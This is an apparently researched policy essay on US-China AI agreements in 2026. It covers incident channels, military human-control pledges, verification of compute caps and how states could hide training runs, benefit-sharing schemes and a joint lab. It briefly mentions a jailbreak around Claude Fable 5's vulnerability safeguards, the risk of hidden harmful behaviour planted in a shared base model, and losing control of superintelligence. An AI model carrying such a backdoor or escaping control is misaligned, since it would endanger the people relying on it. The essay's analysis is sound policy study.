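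*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Xi's September summit at the White House ended without a formal agreement on AI. But a White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), listed two results: a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

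Washington and Beijing did not quite agree on what to call the dialogue. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but The Express Tribune reported that China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but it is a poor start for two governments that need common definitions.

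InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), notes that the fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September arrangements include neither enforcement nor verification.

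It is unclear whether the dialogue had begun by the time the leaders met again. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran a headline reporting that Bessent had announced its launch. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the November talks as still to come. Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models, but public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

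Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reports that he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control. This account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it, because it does not specifically mention military decisions.

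Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond to a request for more information about the agreement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The United States is due to host the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to publish a text.

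### How much does the Shenzhen promise cover?

Bessent described the promise in two ways. He said humans must take part in "any military decisions" by AI, which would bar a drone from choosing its own target. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a weaker limit that would let a commander approve an operation and leave every later choice to machines.

Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' AI and drone capabilities. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military, but Congress has not passed them. Hegseth's plans are easier to reconcile with the narrower reading of the Shenzhen promise.

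Neither reading would be easy to verify. The same computer can recommend an attack or order one, depending on its software, and a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left. Officers could describe their procedures to each other or invite observers to exercises, but either step would reveal how quickly they can respond to an attack.

An unverified promise can still be useful if neither government wants to break it. Neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so the Lima statement mostly commits them to something they already have reason to do. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than agreements on either nuclear weapons or AI alone. This reasoning does not apply to limits on training, where each government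 has a strong reason to cheat and therefore needs evidence that the other has not.

### How inspectors could check large training runs

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and months of work, all of which leave traces that inspectors could follow in several ways.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
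| Chip register | Chips that go missing or change hands | Could begin now for new chips, but nobody has a full count of old ones | How much compute it has, and where |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips and hidden rooms | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods | Layout, equipment and physical security |
| Power monitoring | Large sites and how hard they are working | Meters exist, but readings are ambiguous | Patterns of use |
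| Network monitoring | Heavy data traffic between chips | Probably feasible with current technology | Size and arrangement of computing jobs |
| Checks on declared workloads | False accounts of what chips were doing | Mostly still in research | Code, data and model weights, unless secure equipment conceals them |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites, purchases and projects | Already in use | Nothing by consent, though an accuser may have to expose its sources |

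A register would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip, from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and count the chips. They would also have to monitor Chinese chip factories, since a register of American chips alone would leave out Huawei's. Existing chips would be harder to account for. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so an inspector would not know whether a Chinese declaration had left out a million of them.

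Inspectors also have to look for undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing data centres with their plans to check for hidden rooms full of chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities. Suppliers could also help, because a large data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and sales records for those components might reveal a secret site.

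Power readings give a rough idea of what a known site is doing. Thousands of chips training one model work in step and draw fairly steady power, whereas the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand during the day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says such measurements may distinguish development from deployment but are too coarse to meet any of its verification goals in full. An operator could also disguise a training run by adding or delaying other work.

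Network monitoring relies on the fact that chips training a model together constantly exchange much more data than chips that only answer customers, a difference that is harder to fake. A treaty could slow the connections between groups of chips enough to prevent large training runs while still letting companies serve customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this approach promising but says it has "numerous drawbacks".

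Such limits work better on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text, than on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use because the model spends much of it attempting tasks. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, slower connections will restrain them less.

To check a declared workload, inspectors could ask the developer to keep its code and training data and to record a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. They would then choose a few stretches of the run at random, repeat them on trusted chips and compare the results. Suppose a company gives a tenth of its chip-hours to a secret project and covers the gap with false records. If every false record fails the test, inspectors who check 20 random chip-hours have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

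The calculation is simple, but the repeat run would have to happen on a sealed computer that both countries trust, because neither would hand its best model to the other's inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches that states could eventually combine, which rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

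### Would limits on training leak?

Critics doubt that any limit on compute could last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains the two main reasons. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, and distributed training lets them combine many small data centres that each look harmless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, such as those underwater.

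A hypothetical treaty shows how much these leaks matter. Suppose it caps each training run at 10²⁴ calculations, and an H100-class chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. A run at the cap would keep 1,000 chips busy for 29 days. To exceed the cap a hundredfold in the same time, a cheater would need 100,000 chips, at a site that uses about as much power as a small city and is hard to conceal.

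A country willing to wait longer could cheat with fewer chips. If China hid 1% of the chips in Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate, it would have 6,600, enough to finish the same run in about 14 months. These chips would need only about nine megawatts, no more than many factories use. If foreign intelligence services had a 10% chance of finding the site each month, they would have a 77% chance of finding it before the run ended.

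In the race model's starting example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, an agreement needed an expected penalty of 0.6 for cheating. With a 77% chance of detection, the punishment would have to be about 0.8, so a country caught cheating would lose four-fifths of the difference in value between a safe victory and a disaster. Detection would also have to come before a model is finished, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to take away.

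Splitting the work between sites can make cheating easier to detect. If each of ten sites has a 2% chance of being discovered in a given month, intelligence services have an 18% chance of finding at least one that month, compared with 10% for the single site. More sites also mean more builders, suppliers and engineers who might talk. Detection would be less likely if the ten sites were ordinary data centres with other customers, where the secret work could blend in.

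Better algorithms are the more serious loophole in a compute cap. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that now requires 100 times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in a little over four years. If they cut it by half each year, that would take more than six and a half years. The parties could keep lowering the cap, but it would eventually restrict universities and ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have far more computers to monitor. The parties could instead restrict research into better algorithms, but that is much harder to verify because a few people can test an idea on a small computer and carry it in their heads.

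The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects more broadly that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real contest is over compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count compute and chip factories, which is why most verification proposals begin with them. The institute also argues that China is behind and gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This is a good reason to reject an unverified pause. It has less force against a limit under which Americans could inspect Chinese data centres, at least as long as hidden work and better algorithms did not undermine that limit.

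### What arms control suggests

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and could each carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. The host could cover the warheads on a missile before inspectors counted them, so that inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. A check on AI workloads would have to achieve something similar.

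The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

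The contrast supports inspections but overstates what they achieved, because missiles are also much easier to find than germs. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make biological weapons, and governments worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets. AI is a mixed case, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is as easy to spot as a missile base but a new algorithm is even easier to hide than a flask of anthrax.

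New START, the US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, also expired despite its provisions for inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China is expanding its own. Verification could assure each side about the other's missiles, but it could not make the treaty's limits acceptable while a third country outside the treaty was expanding its arsenal. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same problem if another country, or a company based in one, approached the frontier.

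China and the United States also lack the arms-control experience that Washington and Moscow built over decades. Beijing long resisted nuclear arms talks, and a brief round of official discussions stalled in 2024. In Shenzhen, Bessent said there was "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) also reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". If nuclear talks led to inspections, the two governments would gain some practice before trying to inspect data centres.

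### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a detailed proposal for halting AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

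The draft limits the number of calculations in a training run and enforces the limit by tracking chips and checking how they are used. It also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban addresses the worry about leaks, because inspectors could check very little if a discovery let developers train powerful models on scattered home computers. In the invented example above, the cap would last more than two years longer if algorithmic progress cut the calculations needed for training by half each year instead of by two-thirds.

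Scher and colleagues make verification central because they expect the parties to distrust each other. But the treaty they propose would depend most on its research ban, where verification is weakest. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but to learn what scientists are working on, they would have to interview them, read their records or rely on informants. Both governments would be wary of letting foreigners do that in their leading companies, and many people would object to a state that could forbid a line of computer science research.

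The draft also rests on a belief that neither government has adopted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. For someone who agrees, preventing that would justify nearly any sacrifice, including years of lost medical and economic progress. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead", and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. To support a halt, he would have to accept that stopping those laboratories would make the country safer.

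### Preparing without promising

RAND has proposed a much smaller step, contingency planning with five lines of effort. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises RAND's premise that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests. Neither country would have to limit its AI now. The aim is to be ready if an accident or a sudden jump in capability makes both governments want more than a hotline.

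RAND's earlier paper *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) gives reasons to expect that the two countries might cooperate. It argues that both want to avoid a war through miscalculation, and that neither can cope alone with terrorists who use AGI to develop weapons of mass destruction or with autonomous agents that set off a crisis. It describes the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a modest foundation for further restraint, but warns that progress will need careful diplomacy.

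Brookings recommends talks that would fit this approach. Officials would describe how they identify and reduce a particular risk, update each other regularly and perhaps promise to contact each other when something urgent happens. They would not negotiate, so either side could adopt a useful precaution without a formal commitment. According to VOA, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

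The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Building that capacity would mean developing and testing the necessary equipment before deciding whether to slow down.

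Preparing for verification would cost both governments little money and would not slow either of them down. But it could become an excuse for delay, since officials can study verification for years while their companies build more powerful systems. Its value depends on how long the verification equipment takes to develop compared with how much warning the governments get. If a serious accident persuaded them to stop AI development next year, they could count chips and visit large data centres fairly soon, but they would have no proven way to check what the chips were doing without exposing the models.

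## What would be shared, and why would a rival believe the promise?

Most promises to share the benefits of AI would have to be kept after the race is won. Inspectors can check what a country is doing with its chips now, but not what it will do then. Whether a rival should believe such a promise depends partly on which benefits the other country offers, because a government can cut off some overnight but can never take others back.

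### What a winner could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* covers sharing resources, access and money. Two rival powers could share safety research and a say in decisions as well. It also matters whether the winner rents out compute or gives the other side the chips.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it add military power? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Future payments, but not money already paid | Indirectly, since the recipient can buy chips or weapons |
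| Access to models over the internet | Yes, within hours | Some, within the provider's limits |
| Rented compute | Yes, within hours | Yes, if the recipient can train or run its own models |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | Only by force or a remote switch, though chips age | Yes |
| Model weights and know-how | No | A lot, if the recipient has enough chips |
| Safety research | No | Usually little |
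| A say in decisions | Yes, if the giver controls the machines | Little, but a veto could hold the giver back |

Chips and model weights are hard to take back, which makes them a credible offer, but they also have the most military use. A cautious leader would rather sell access to a model on its own computers, where it can monitor customers and stop them from modifying the model. Recipients have the least reason to rely on that kind of benefit, because the leader can cut it off.

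Some arrangements fall in between. A cloud company can give customers direct control of its machines, or it can offer ready-made tools for building applications, which leave them less freedom to develop new models. The value of each benefit also depends on the others. For example, stolen or donated weights would help China less while it was short of chips to run them.

Safety research is the easiest thing to share. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a collision between satellites would hurt everyone. But some safety information reveals how strong a country's AI is. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, warns that the institutes could lose a competitive advantage by sharing detailed forecasts of capabilities.

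A say in decisions could mean a seat on the board that oversees the winner's AI, or a veto over how the winner uses it. The seat would give the rival little influence if the host government could ignore the board's votes. A technical lock that stopped a model from running without both countries' approval would be stronger, but the country hosting the computers would have plenty of time to break it.

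### The windfall clause

Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, firms would promise in advance to share any enormous profits they later made. The profit threshold for sharing could be as high as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output, so a firm that signs early gives up very little of what it expects to earn.

Bova and colleagues used the race model described earlier to work out when competing firms would sign the clause, and whether signing would make them safer. The clause can help because it shrinks the prize, which gives the follower less reason to cut safety.

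In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.25 without a clause. Suppose both firms think that giving the prize to the chosen causes would be 40% as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, a pledge of 83% of the prize then allows full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.53. The leader gains because it will almost certainly receive its smaller share, whereas without the pledge a disaster would probably have destroyed the whole prize.

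In this version of the model, where the firms know each other's capabilities, the smallest pledge that guarantees full safety is also the best one for the leader. Firms will generally accept less attractive causes as the race becomes more dangerous. The leader in the example would sign even if it considered the donations nearly 80% as bad as a disaster.

The clause doesn't help when the leader is far enough ahead to be fully safe without it, since the leader would be giving away money for nothing. It also fails if the firms too strongly dislike the causes the money would go to. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects firms from giving away their winnings while a rival keeps its own, but it also means a single firm can block the clause by refusing to sign.

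Bova and colleagues call an early clause credible because firms would usually lose by abandoning it during the race. But the temptation to abandon it is greatest after the race, when the winner in the example could raise its payoff from 0.67 to 1 by keeping everything. They accept that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. OpenAI's history also gives reason for doubt. It originally capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that structure to attract investment.

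The model can be extended to cover payments to the loser, which governments would probably choose over giving to charity. Suppose the loser values the money as highly as the same share of its own victory, while the winner dislikes paying its rival as much as it would dislike the rival's victory. A pledge of 42% of the prize is then enough for full safety, half as much as in the charity example. But if both countries think there is only an even chance that either would pay if it won, the pledge has to double to 83%. If they put the chance below 42%, even a promise of the entire prize is too small.

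### Why a winner might stop paying

Suppose Washington promises Beijing a fifth of its AI income if China slows down. At first Beijing can enforce the bargain by threatening to race again. But the threat weakens as China falls further behind, and if the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, Beijing can no longer enforce the bargain and any further payment would be voluntary. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party will later have the power and the motive to break it. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they may refuse a bargain that would have left both countries better off.

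The winner might still pay. As Bostrom argued, an enormously rich country would hardly miss the money, and it might want to keep its word for the sake of its allies. But governments often fail to make even cheap transfers. No court can enforce the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023.

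### How quickly access can disappear

In June 2026 the US government showed how easily it can withdraw access to American AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

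Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

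The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, having first let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. The government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

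Customers in friendly countries lost access to the models within hours, for reasons they could not examine. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and citing his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. The cutoff did not break a promise to a rival, because Anthropic did not officially offer its models in China, and nothing suggests that Washington was trying to extract a concession from anyone. But Beijing has much less reason than London to expect gentle treatment, and it now knows that an American company's promise of access lasts only as long as the US government allows.

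The order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost access too. That harm might discourage a government from issuing such orders often. If companies learn to verify their users' nationality, Washington will be able to cut off one country without cutting off its own citizens, and a promise of access will be even less reassuring.

### Can the promise be made safer?

The simplest remedy is to pay in advance, so that the recipient doesn't have to trust the winner to keep its promise. But the payer then has to trust the recipient, since China could take American money, spend it on Huawei chips and go on racing. The payer also has to find the money now, before AI has produced the wealth to be shared.

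Cross-ownership would give each country shares in the other's AI companies. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* discusses a related idea, an AI Growth Bond, in which a public body or group of governments buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad. Shares rise in value with the companies' profits, so nobody has to guess beforehand how much AI will be worth. But a foreign shareholder depends on the host government not to freeze or seize its shares. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington might hesitate to seize China's shares in American companies if Beijing could respond by seizing equally valuable American shares in Chinese companies. It would have less reason to hesitate if only American companies had succeeded, because the shares Beijing could seize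 would be worth much less.

Putting compute on the recipient's territory is more reliable, because the winner would have to send soldiers or saboteurs to take it back. If the chips contained a remote off switch, the recipient would be as dependent as a cloud customer. Without one, the giver would permanently strengthen a rival's military. Even then, the chips would lose value if deliveries stopped. If the two countries began with equal computing capacity, and America's tripled each year while China's stayed the same, China would have a ninth of America's capacity after two years. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips also shows that it may not want a benefit that depends on further American deliveries.

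Governments could also transfer benefits in stages. The United States might deliver a twentieth of the promised chips, wait for inspectors to confirm that China had kept its commitments, and then deliver the next twentieth. Neither country would lose much if the other stopped. This works best when AI progresses gradually and both countries expect the exchange to continue for a long time. A sudden jump in capability could give one country a decisive advantage between deliveries, leaving it no reason to continue. A known final delivery is also a weak point, because the country making it would get nothing later in return.

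These remedies can be combined. For example, China might accept a first delivery of chips followed by dividends, because it would keep the chips if the dividends stopped. The United States would have to decide whether the added trust was worth the military risk of supplying the chips, and that risk is hardest to accept when AI is most powerful.

### Why money may not be enough

A defeated government would have other fears even if the income were completely reliable. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that sharing financial proceeds may not satisfy countries that want to determine their own technological future. The problem is worse for a great power that expects its rival to dominate it militarily.

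Compensation can remove only the part of a government's fear that is about money. Suppose that China's enmity of 0.8 in the race model consists of 0.6 from fear for its security and 0.2 from the prospect of lost income, a division invented for illustration. Perfect compensation for the income would reduce the enmity to 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, the United States could then maintain safety of 0.33 instead of 0.25, which still leaves a two-thirds chance of disaster.

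China's leaders also fear for the regime, and access to American AI could make that fear worse. Chen Yixin put hostile messages from foreign models first on his list of risks. A free American chatbot that will discuss Tiananmen Square is a danger to the Party, even if it might benefit a Chinese student. Dividends also wouldn't protect officials who thought Washington meant to remove them from power.

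A dominant United States might share some benefits with its rivals to assure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* raises this possibility, but warns that sharing with rivals would be politically harder and riskier than sharing with other countries. It would also face the commitment problem, because a promise to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone means much less once the United States can disable it. To reassure China fully, the United States would probably have to let it keep enough power to defend itself, which means sharing AI capability as well as income.

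### One laboratory for two countries

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose sharing AI capability from the start. Both countries would receive each new model at the same time, so neither would have to wait for a victorious rival to share its gains. The proposal relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leader gives its rival a copy of its best model, the rival catches up at once.

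A simple agreement to exchange models would not be credible, because either country could keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib instead propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world, so that both countries know they are at the frontier. It would merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally. Otherwise, one might be able to run thousands of times more copies than the other.

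The equal split would be very hard for Washington to accept. If the two countries' inference compute were in the same proportion as the supercomputers in Epoch AI's 2025 survey, an equal split would cut the American share by two-fifths and triple China's. Washington's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres moved in the opposite direction.

Espionage would be less of a problem for the base model, since both countries would already have it. Goldstein and Salib even count the exchange of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage. But each country would still have secrets in its own version and in its military applications, and its rival's researchers would be well placed to learn them. Sabotage is a more serious worry, because if one country's employees could hide a harmful behaviour in the base model, the other could not safely use it to run weapons or defend power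 stations.

Secret parallel projects are the hardest test for a joint laboratory. A project with a tenth of the laboratory's compute would be about 17 months behind if it started from nothing, again assuming that the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year. But a member government could instead start from the shared base model and secretly train it into something better than its partner has. This training could be largely reinforcement learning, which inspectors struggle to distinguish from ordinary use. The joint laboratory would therefore need much of the verification that Goldstein and Salib's design seems to avoid.

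Private companies could cause the same problem openly. If Anthropic or Google overtook the joint laboratory, the United States would regain its lead without cheating. Washington would have to bring these companies into the project, hold them back or make them share their models too.

To run the laboratory together, the two governments would also have to agree on when a model was too dangerous to train further, whether allies could use it, and who could dismiss the director. If they had equal votes, any serious disagreement could stop work. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to manage the danger of uncontrollable AI more responsibly than two competing laboratories would, and a deadlock might give safety researchers more time. But it would also let rivals catch up, and once the laboratory was no longer the best, each government would have good reason to put its money elsewhere.

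The location of the computers would also matter. A country that kept the weights and its half of the inference compute at home would still have both if the partnership collapsed. The laboratory would then solve much of the commitment problem, but a collapse would leave two rivals with equally powerful AI and no further agreement on how to use it.

### What China offers other countries

Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. This addresses the problem of revocable access, at least for countries other than the United States, because neither Beijing nor the developer can take back a downloaded copy. The recipient therefore needs no promise of future access to that model.

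A country that uses an open Chinese model still needs chips, electricity and skilled engineers to run it, and depends on Chinese companies for the next version. Open release is also a safety risk, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people build weapons. And it is weak evidence of how China would behave if it were winning. A company that is behind gains users and influence by giving its models away, while a leader has more to lose. If Chinese companies took the lead, they or their government might decide to keep the best models private.

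The Chinese government also included "shared benefits" among the principles of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and has promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries. Xi has proposed a cloud platform to the BRICS countries. If China ran the computers, it could withdraw the platform more easily than an open-weight model. A government that had moved its hospitals or tax office onto the platform could then end up in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

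China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Gallo and colleagues describe it as a way for China to lead the coordination of international AI regulation, in contrast to Washington's looser approach to rules. A country with no advanced AI industry might find a seat in this organization more attractive than a discount on a foreign chatbot. The seat's value would depend on whether members could outvote Beijing and whether Chinese companies would have to follow the organization's decisions.

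## Does a lead help or hinder an agreement?

A winner can break its promises once the race is over, so Washington and Beijing would have to settle the important terms while each can still enforce them. The United States would enter those talks with a lead, which gives it time, chips and technology to bargain with but may also make Beijing see any limit Washington proposes as a way to keep China in second place.

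A gap in power does not by itself rule out a bargain, because the weaker country could accept worse terms. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when fighting costs both of them something and a settlement could spare them the loss. His answers included disagreement about who would win, and promises that one country would later have reason to break. A costly AI race raises the same question of why the US and China would not settle instead.

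### How a lead could help

A country that is far ahead risks less by stopping. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. But if its lead were long enough for it to pause, watch China and resume in time, and this cut the second risk to 5%, the same government would do better to wait.

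The leading country also has more to bargain with. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and distillation. It expects such a lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would slow.

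A long lead might even persuade the rival to give up. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China terms once it was clear that America would win. There is some evidence that Chinese researchers can lose heart. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had impressed many of them "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up. But their companies kept competing, and by November Zhipu was aiming for a model that could train itself. It would also be hard to convince Beijing that it had lost if, as Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, China would have "a clear path to being competitive" once its leaders took AGI seriously, at least until American laboratories improved their security.

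Governments have sometimes signed arms agreements that kept them behind their rivals. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by listing the battleships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap. The United States had the largest building programme and could afford to outbuild both. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept, because an unlimited race would have left it further behind. The treaty held for over a decade, but Japan resented the ratio and withdrew at the end of 1936.

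### The rival must also stop

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that the competition would not end when one country built AGI. If the United States built it first, China could still build its own a year later. An AI system that could disrupt American nuclear command and control, for example, would be dangerous even if it worked only a small percentage of the time, and even if the United States had a more reliable one. Each country therefore needs the other never to reach certain capabilities.

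On this view, winning would require China to yield and the United States to verify that it had. Otherwise a Chinese project might continue in secret and overtake the American one, or lose control of its AI in the rush to catch up. Adler thinks Beijing might yield only if the United States had a dominant lead, and he doubts that the United States can count on getting one. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because the leader would need a breakthrough that it could defend.

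On Adler's argument, racing loses one of its main attractions, which is that the winner would not have to trust anyone. Inspectors would need much the same methods to confirm a Chinese surrender as to confirm a mutual halt, and those methods are immature. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on the technology. A surrender would probably also be harder to check than a mutual halt, because China would have more reason to cheat if it had yielded under pressure than if it had won equal limits on the United States.

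### How a lead could hinder

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. If a cap on new training runs applied equally to both countries, both would give up further progress, but China would also give up its chance to catch up, and American companies would keep their larger stock of chips.

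The Soviet Union made a similar objection in 1946. The United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first, since otherwise Soviet scientists would have to stop while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge of how to build them. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

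The leader has its own reasons to refuse an agreement. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. A government that expects to be stronger next year has reason to postpone talks until then.

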